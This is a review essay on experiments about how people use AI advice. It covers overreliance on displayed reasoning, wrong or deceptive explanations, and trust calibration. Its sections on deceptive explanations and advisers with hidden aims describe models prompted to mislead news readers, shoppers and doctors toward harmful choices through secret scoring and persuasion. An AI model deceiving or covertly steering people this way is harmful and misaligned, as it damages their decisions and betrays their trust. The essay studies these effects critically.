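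*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared displayed reasoning with an explanation written afterwards. Participants saw hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

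| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Answer and a case for it, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning, and answer | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning and answer | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. This is more favourable than the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning is "persuasive but not informative". But each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so chance could easily explain the improvement. The difference between full reasoning and an explanation written afterwards was even smaller. In 56.5% of cases, participants rated the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer,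 compared with 83.0% for the explanation written afterwards.

A larger experiment found no benefit. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people answer ten law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was right on five. People who saw only the AI's answers got 6.18 right on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11 but trusted the AI more. People who saw the full reasoning got 5.46, but they used a different model and had to press a button to see the AI's answer, so the full reasoning may not have caused the lower score.

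### The hiring experiment

Unlike these studies, a preregistered experiment by Chen and colleagues gave participants information that the AI lacked. The 752 participants, recruited online, acted as hiring managers and decided whether to hire candidates whose education and experience were rated from 1 to 5. To work out what the employer wanted, they studied ten past decisions, which the AI also received. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final.

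After judging 20 candidates, participants began to see a third rating, for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting someone. This rating counted for more than either of the other two in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating, and showed them the ten past decisions again, now with personality ratings. Participants then judged another 20 candidates. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating and less accurate than people with it.

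One group saw only the AI's recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw brief reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
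| Gain in accuracy from first to second phase (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups became much more accurate once they had the personality rating, and all relied less on the AI. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often than people who saw none, and the difference was larger in the second phase, when they had better reason to overrule it. Their accuracy also improved less, by 2.0 points with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and 3.2 with extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the AI, so shortening it would not obviously solve the problem.

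The design rules out two common explanations for overreliance. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer could not have anchored their first judgement. They also knew that the AI lacked the personality rating, so they could not have followed it in the belief that it had taken everything into account. Some may have been unsure how much weight to give the rating after seeing only ten examples, but people in the group without reasoning had the same difficulty.

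The title's claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge is too strong, because people who saw extensive reasoning still achieved more than four-fifths of the gain achieved by people who saw none. The p-values imply that the true loss could be between almost zero and about four points with brief reasoning, and between about one and five points with extensive reasoning.

Part of the apparent loss may also come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They report that seeing the AI's reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, when it made sense to follow the AI more. A group that starts out more accurate gains less even if it ends up as accurate as the others. The higher agreement in the second phase is better evidence of a problem, but it includes cases where the person already agreed with the AI or where the AI was right. Since participants answered before seeing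 the advice, the researchers could have reported relative self-reliance, which would show how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation.

The task was also artificial. Real managers don't receive their impressions of a candidate as a number from 1 to 5, and no formula determines whom they should have hired. About 60% of participants had some experience of hiring, but the task gave them little chance to use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might resist the model's reasoning because they have more confidence in their own knowledge, or might find the reasoning more convincing if it uses the language of their field. Only studies of professional work can show which of these happens.

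The most important limitation is that participants did not see the model's original reasoning. It was too long to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for a "clear and unambiguous" decision and ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide". These instructions probably removed much of the doubt that might distinguish the model's reasoning from an argument written afterwards. This could matter because people in Park and colleagues' experiment were less likely to notice errors when the reasoning sounded confident.

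The employer's past decisions gave good reason for doubt. Two of the ten past candidates had identical ratings for education and experience, yet one was hired and the other rejected. In an example from the study, the AI recommends rejecting a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief reasoning cites a better-educated past candidate with the same experience whom the employer had rejected. It does not mention another past candidate who was equally well educated as the rejected one and had even less experience, but was hired. A version that pointed out these conflicts might have reminded participants that education and experience did not fully determine the employer's decisions, and that they had a third rating to consult.

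## What happens when the explanation is itself wrong or deceptive?

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Suppose the system rightly recommends rejecting a weak applicant but cites the personal statement, when the real weakness is the grades. The reviewer may make the right decision but come away with a false idea of what a bad statement looks like. Or the reviewer may see that the statement is good and admit the applicant. When the advice itself is wrong, for example because the system has misread a grading scale, the explanation may be so convincing that nobody opens the transcript. In the worst case, the deception is deliberate. A university that secretly preferred applicants who can pay full fees could instruct the system to reject the others on academic grounds, using reasons chosen to survive the checks a busy reviewer is likely to make.

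### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked what people learn from wrong explanations of right answers. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more alone. The AI's classifications were always right. One group saw explanations of up to three sentences that fitted the classification, while another saw explanations that did not, such as ones citing Art Deco features in an Art Nouveau building. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

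| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the result a misinformation effect, after the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's work on how misleading information distorts memories. They conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone, but their evidence is weak. Once the help ended, people who had read wrong explanations scored nine points below those who had read right ones, a difference of about half a building out of six that was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085). Those who had read wrong explanations scored only two points below people who had seen answers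 without explanations, and twelve points above people who had received no help. Wrong explanations seem to have deprived people of a chance to learn, rather than leaving them worse off than before. Spitzer and colleagues also stress how far accuracy fell when the help ended, but most of the fall came from losing answers that were always right, since accuracy fell by 22.7 points after wrong explanations and by 22.5 after answers alone.

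The descriptions are better evidence that people absorbed faulty reasons. People who had read wrong explanations scored significantly lower on their descriptions than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046). However, people who had read correct explanations also scored slightly lower than the answer-only group, which suggests the scores were noisy.

While people had the AI's help, every mistake they made was a rejection of correct advice. They rejected it 14.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong, 12.1% when there was no explanation and 7.5% when the explanation was correct. Only the difference between correct and wrong explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.021), so the experiment gives stronger evidence that correct explanations help than that wrong ones harm.

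The participants were novices, and expertise probably matters. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on bird identification by Morrison and colleagues, who sorted decisions by whether the AI's advice was right and whether its explanation was right. Wrong explanations led people who knew little about birds to rely on the AI inappropriately.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues reported a larger effect in *Explanations considered harmful*, an exploratory study of logic puzzles. In the study, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence worked on 19 puzzles with a mock-up of ChatGPT that answered 13 of them correctly. Seven of the correct answers came with sound explanations and six with misleading ones, which gave an irrelevant reason for the answer. In one puzzle, the student had to find the odd word out. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but said the other words were all colours, when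 they were all names of flowers.

When the advice was right, students were much less accurate with misleading explanations than with sound ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen student's score with sound explanations would be higher than one with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Students' confidence did not differ significantly (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students were so satisfied with the explanations that they never checked the advice. That cannot fully explain the lower accuracy, because students who accepted right advice without checking it would have solved the puzzle. More students must have rejected the advice, which fits the study's finding that students held on to their first answers more firmly when the explanation was misleading.

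The sound and misleading explanations also accompanied different puzzles, so harder puzzles could explain part of the gap. The study found that misleading explanations harmed weaker students more (p = 0.04), but it compared only the top and bottom quarters of a class of 22, and selected those quarters using the same accuracy scores it then compared.

Readers who spot a faulty reason still need to check the answer itself before rejecting it, for instance by looking at the applicant's grades as well as the personal statement.

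### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers usually study this by giving a model a wrong answer and asking it to argue for it, rather than waiting for the model to make a mistake. To a reader, the result resembles an explanation of a genuine mistake, but the instructions may make it more one-sided than a model's ordinary explanations.

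In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions, chose the second-best answer to each, and told a model to convince readers that this answer was definitely correct. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 defended the wrong answer, "trouble", by writing that governments run into all sorts of conflicts and challenges.

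Crowd workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was sizeable. The questions were the same for all three models, so the ratings before any explanation should have been about equal, but they differed by up to 0.78. That difference between batches of raters is larger than the effect of any model's explanations, so the figures are weak evidence of which model persuades best.

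Ajwani and colleagues then had another model label the persuasion techniques in the explanations. For commonsense questions, between 79% and 90% of the explanations emphasised the advantages of the wrong answer over the other options, and 67% to 79% selected evidence that favoured it. Only 10% to 28% contained a logical fallacy. The researchers had told the models to say why the other options were wrong, which explains some of these results. They did not label explanations of right answers, but they expect those to use the same techniques, in which case readers could not treat the techniques as a warning sign.

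An experiment can show whether arguments make people less discerning only if it includes right answers as well as wrong ones. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 commonsense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages the results for their two sets of 50 questions.

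| What raters saw with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in plausibility ratings between right and wrong answers. Arguing for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible, as expected, but arguing for a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious. Arguments against right answers lowered their ratings the most, by more than a point. Showing both sides did not restore the original gap.

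The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which may explain part of the narrowing. The comparison between arguments for and against is more reliable, and the difference was almost a full point for the same wrong answers. Right answers still scored about a point higher than wrong ones on average, so people who had to choose between the two would probably have chosen correctly most of the time. But these were questions on which ordinary people are as expert as anyone. A reader who judges a diagnosis or a foreign transcript can rely less on common sense.

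### Explanations written to deceive

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines what an explanation adds to an AI's verdict, which neither experiment with commonsense questions shows. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, sometimes wrongly, and they could revise their rating. The AI gave only a verdict in half of the design and added an explanation in the other half.

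The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write the deceptive explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" for a false headline or "This is false because" for a true one. They kept the explanations that fitted the headlines best. A model that had misjudged a headline could have written the same sentences, so readers could not tell from the text alone whether an explanation was deceptive or mistaken.

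| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 (p = 0.009) | −0.72 (p = 0.0001) |

Wrong verdicts did more harm when they came with deceptive explanations, but most of the harm came from the verdicts themselves. For both true and false headlines, adding the explanation increased the harm by a little under half. As in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, it was easier to persuade people to doubt something true than to believe something false.

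The finding in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, needs more caution. Ratings moved further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones, but Danry and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Deceptive explanations may also have had more room to change ratings. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

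To test whether more reflective people resist deception better, participants took a three-question version of the cognitive reflection test, in which the intuitive answer to each question is wrong. Those who scored higher were not significantly less affected by deceptive verdicts or explanations. On true headlines, the estimates leaned towards protection, by 0.16 points for verdicts and a further 0.25 for explanations, but chance could easily produce figures of that size (p = 0.20 and 0.15). Three questions are also a crude measure of reflection, so the experiment does not rule out a protective effect.

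Knowing more about the topic did not clearly protect people either. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). They rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed. Wrong verdicts had larger effects on people who trusted AI more, but adding an explanation increased the effect by about the same amount whether people trusted AI a little or a lot.

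An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. "This quotation is false because the senator died a year before the speech" is valid, even if the senator was alive at the time, whereas "this quotation is false because the senator is unpopular" is not. When deceptive explanations supported false headlines, invalid ones produced less belief than valid ones, by 0.35 points (p = 0.02), roughly the amount that explanations had added to belief. When deceptive explanations argued against true headlines, invalid ones were no less effective than valid ones.

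Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could make them more resilient. It might help against careless deception, but a logically valid argument can still have a false premise. To reject such an argument, the reader has to check the facts, such as whether the senator was alive. The set also contained only 28 deceptive explanations, so each comparison of valid with invalid ones relies on a handful of texts.

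### Advisers with hidden aims

Besides justifying a verdict, a conversational adviser can choose what to mention, answer objections and offer reassurance. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested experimentally how far such an adviser could mislead people. *PNAS* published the experiment in September 2026.

The 233 participants considered either hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product with subscription fees that exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One version of the adviser had instructions to serve the user. Another had a secret scoring system that gave 100 points for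 steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Helpful adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
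| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, but the effect size in the text is consistent with the table's figures. Citing the published version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a harmful option roughly five- to eightfold.

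The list of tactics made no clear difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough without it. This is less surprising given that the adviser without the list was still told to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities, and was given the user's personality test scores. GPT-4o would also have learned a lot about persuasion from its training data.

The experiment tested whole conversations, so it cannot show what explanations contributed. The comparison group talked to a helpful adviser, and nobody saw the harmful recommendation without reasons. Where the researchers analysed the tactics, justification accounted for only 15.8% of the adviser's replies about purchases and 8.8% of those about personal problems. Appeals to pleasant feelings were more common, at 29.8% and 45.8%, and made-up information was rare. The products were also imaginary and unbranded, so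 participants could not look them up, and participants had nothing at stake in their choices.

Professional knowledge may not be enough to resist a misleading AI adviser. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 doctors with expertise in neurocritical care made decisions about cases from that field. Each doctor used the same model twice, once when it was instructed to steer them towards correct options and once towards harmful ones. With the harmful instructions, the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced doctors had no clear advantage. Because the comparison is with an adviser that steered doctors towards correct options, the figures combine the loss of good help with the effect of bad help.

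An AI may be able to sway decisions without deceiving anyone when the evidence leaves room for judgement. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who did not know about the coin toss, chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They may have gone along to save effort rather than because the arguments convinced them. Either way, the overall result could depend on whoever set the agent's preferences, even if every argument was sound.

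### What questionnaires miss

The Eurovision experiment seems to contradict all this, because made-up explanations appeared to lower people's compliance with the AI while raising their stated trust. Spillner and colleagues told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Some of the explanations nevertheless praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, and no participant pointed out the mismatch. Most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, although several added that the AI had too little information to judge a song.

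The fall in compliance was small. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who saw made-up ones. Chance could easily account for this difference, and on average both groups adopted the AI's answer in only 8% of the cases where it contradicted them. The experiment therefore does not show that the explanations either persuaded people or put them off. Among the minority who answered the trust question, the median on a scale from −2 to 2 was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them. Participants were probably hard to sway whatever the explanation said, because the task was a matter of taste and they had committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's.

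Anyone who looked only at the trust scores would have concluded that made-up explanations made the AI more influential. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a similar mismatch between trust and behaviour. Participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice, and then made donation decisions with real incentives. They rated chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

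People can also report about as much trust after reading wrong explanations as after reading right ones. In the experiment with buildings, average trust was 48.8% with right explanations and 47.1% with wrong ones. Both were slightly above the 44.7% for answers alone, even though wrong explanations did not improve accuracy.

Helpfulness ratings did not reflect a good deal of the harm in the hidden-aim experiment. For personal problems, 86.4% of participants called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1% for the adviser that served the user. For purchases, the share fell from 97.5% to 86.8% with the hidden aim, and to 78.9% when the adviser also had the list of tactics. Participants' comments suggest that some had noticed something the ratings would not have shown. Nobody who discussed purchases with the adviser that served the user mentioned signs of an ulterior motive,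 but 13.2% did when the adviser had a hidden aim and 28.9% did when it also had the tactics.

The doctors noticed less. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two of the 225 doctors suspected that it was systematically steering them. Asking people what influenced them is also unreliable. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked their specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

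## When do explanations correct undue distrust, and when do they cause it?

The doctors and shoppers in the last section trusted a bad adviser too much, but people also trust good advisers too little. A reviewer who thinks the screening system is less accurate than it is (undertrust) will overrule sound recommendations (underreliance). Explaining the recommendations may increase the reviewer's trust or reduce it further.

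### What undertrust costs

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy people lost by going against AI advice. In it, 240 people who had bought or valued used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They went against the advice in 30.5% of cases, correcting an AI error in 9.7% of all cases and rejecting a right answer in 20.8%. They therefore judged about 64% of the prices correctly, eleven percentage points fewer than if they had always followed the AI. Participants got no feedback after each car, so they had no way of finding this out.

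Professionals may also make worse decisions when they distrust algorithms. Ahn and colleagues cite Grove and Meehl's review of 136 comparisons between algorithms and human judges, mostly clinicians, on health-related predictions. The algorithms did better in 64 comparisons, the human judges did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. Grove and Meehl nevertheless found that few people used algorithms for such decisions.

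### Where undertrust comes from

Forecasters who can use either a person or a more accurate statistical algorithm "often choose the human forecaster", a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015 (quoted in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*). Their experiments traced this to seeing the algorithm make mistakes, after which people avoided it even when it clearly outperformed human judgement (*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, 2026).

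Ahn's speed-dating experiments show a similar effect from one case to the next. Telling people the true outcomes made them give the AI's estimates more weight on average, but they also moved their own estimate away from the AI's more often, in 6.57% of cases compared with 3.17% without feedback. Trust fell most after someone had adopted the AI's estimate and then learned that their own first guess had been closer. The AI was about 79% accurate, so most people who use such a system for long enough will have that experience.

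Overconfidence produces undertrust even in people who have had no bad experience with the system. Suppose a reviewer is right about 70% of applications and the system about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the system is right 63% of the time. A reviewer who mistakenly believes their own accuracy is 85%, but reasons correctly from that estimate, will put the system's chance of being right at 41% and stick to their own answer.

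People can also distrust a recommendation because it looks strange. Ahn and colleagues describe work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Such people would take a surprising recommendation as evidence that the system is bad. But a surprising recommendation that turns out to be right is the most useful kind, because the reviewer would not have reached it alone.

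Aversion to algorithms varies with the task and the person. Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that it was stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) links it to ethical concerns about high-risk decisions and the difficulty of understanding a system that people see as a black box. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), experts in a field are often more averse than others.

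### People who prefer algorithms

Other experiments found no general bias against algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them, and they did not systematically favour the human answers.

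What people say they prefer can also differ from what they follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. These results compare groups, so they don't show that the people who preferred a human would have followed the AI just as readily. But they suggest that a survey of preferences would have underestimated the AI's influence.

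Giving people a reason to distrust a chatbot may not reduce its influence either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly less effect.

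So only some people distrust AI and need reassurance, and only at some moments. An explanation aimed at them would have to reassure them without also reassuring people who already trust the system.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that did this. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

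| | Science questions | Science questions, overconfident AI | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per condition | 30 graduates | 30 graduates | 20 doctors |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy of people alone | 67% | 67% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 71% | 64% | 71% |

Before testing any explanations, the researchers examined how trust affected reliance when the person and the AI disagreed. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% otherwise.

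They then had GPT-4o write explanations of three or four sentences. When a participant's last trust rating was below 5, the assistant added a supporting explanation, with reasons for its answer. When the rating was above 8, the assistant kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For a diagnosis of laryngitis, the counter-explanation was that pain in the right tonsil might indicate a different infection. They tested the two kinds of explanation separately and then together.

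When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Most of the low-trust improvements and all of the high-trust ones were statistically significant.

Another experiment replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered each science question ten times. Its most common answer was used as the advice, and one of its lines of reasoning as the explanation. Thirty people received both the advice and the explanations, and another thirty received the same kind of advice without explanations.

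| Cases where the person and the AI disagreed | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are among the most encouraging results for any kind of explanation, but they come from small samples. In most conditions, fewer than ten people disagreed with the AI often enough at low or high trust for the researchers to calculate individual rates. The researchers therefore pooled decisions across people, which gives more weight to those who were often distrustful. The explanations may also have changed the trust ratings. If so, the people who reported low trust in one condition are not comparable to those who did in the other.

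The experiments also cannot fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the time people spent on them. Anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, while people without one could decide at once. The researchers tested a 10-second delay when trust was low, with a message that the AI was thinking, and it did not help. But that delay came before the AI's answer, when people had nothing new to think about.

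The doctors' low trust was also less clearly mistaken than the label suggests, because they were slightly more accurate than the AI. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the doctor would be right in about 48% of disagreements, the AI in about 41%, and neither in the rest. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future versions should compare a user's trust with the assistant's actual accuracy, instead of treating every low rating as a problem.

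A working system would also have to find out how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. The best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings of their trust. The system could instead ask for a rating after each decision. In a check on the science questions, asking hardly changed how people behaved, but a busy reviewer may soon stop answering honestly.

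### Whether explanations change minds

Most systems show everyone the same explanation. In the used-car experiment, doing so raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). The share of wrong advice that they overrode stayed near 40% (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). These averages are not enough to conclude that explanations corrected undertrust without doing harm.

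*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejects that conclusion because the effects on right and wrong advice did not detectably differ (p = 0.39). The experiment also had limited power to detect a loss, because each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points in error-catching to a rise of about four. The paper interprets the results to mean that people followed the AI more, and were right more often because the AI was right three times out of four. The explanations described how the AI had assessed the price, so they gave people no new evidence about the car.

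The researchers also tried explaining the advice by showing some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications, alongside the overall verdict. They had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts matched, so a match was no sign that the advice was right. People still took it as confirmation. When the verdicts matched, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and reduced the share of the AI's errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

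Spillner and colleagues analysed data from 283 participants who used students' records to predict whether each of 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction, so the experiment showed directly when they changed their minds. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. When it correctly disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48% of the time, leaving about half of these mistakes uncorrected. When it disagreed but was wrong, participants still gave up their correct answer 34% of the time.

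Participants often barely looked at the explanations. Half of all final decisions took less than six seconds, and people took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart roughly tripled the time people took, and a written explanation quadrupled it. In one written or charted explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. People who decided quickly were no less accurate, which suggests that they were skimming easy cases rather than clicking at random.

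Written explanations and bar charts changed more minds than highlighting, although all three showed the same kind of feature scores. Among people with no experience of AI, a written explanation multiplied the odds of changing their minds by about 6.5 (plausible range 2 to 22). Among people with experience, the same statistical model implies a factor of only about 1.8.

| Readers of written explanations | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
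|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The inexperienced readers lost most of their undertrust, but they followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. The experienced readers told the two apart better, though only about as well as the average across all participants. They did worse with bar charts, switching to the advice 59.0% of the time when it was wrong and 53.0% of the time when it was right.

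These comparisons are only suggestive. Spillner and colleagues analysed the data this way after abandoning their original questions. They also tested highlighting and no explanation in one round, then written explanations and bar charts in a later round with a different AI, so the format may not be the only reason for the differences.

### How explanations put people off good advice

Srinivasan and Thomason found that the explanations that helped distrustful users could backfire when everyone saw them with every answer. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, people with low trust rejected more correct advice when every answer came with a supporting explanation than when none did. For the doctors, constant explanations made final decisions less accurate. The researchers suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing any of them. They had instructed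 GPT-4o to argue convincingly for whatever answer the AI gave, and the AI was wrong about nine times in 30. Participants learned the right answer each time, so they repeatedly discovered that they had read a confident argument for a wrong answer.

A bad reason can also discredit the good advice it accompanies, as it did for Spitzer's novices and for the master's students solving logic puzzles. Rejecting advice because of a bad reason can be sensible, since a system that reasons badly is often wrong. How much a flaw should count depends on how much more often flaws accompany wrong advice than right advice. Suppose the screening system is right about 80% of applications, and its explanations contain an obvious flaw in 10% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. A recommendation with a flawed explanation then has a 50% chance of being right. If flaws appear in 15% of right recommendations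 and 20% of wrong ones, the chance is 75%, and a reviewer who rejects every flawed explanation will reject three right recommendations for each wrong one. Language models can give poor reasons for good answers, so their users may easily be in the second situation without knowing it.

Visible disagreement can have the same effect as a flaw. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. Contradictions within a single explanation seem more useful, since in Kim's experiment they mainly reduced reliance on wrong answers. Such a contradiction is a defect in the AI's case for that answer, while a second adviser may disagree even when the AI's reasoning is sound.

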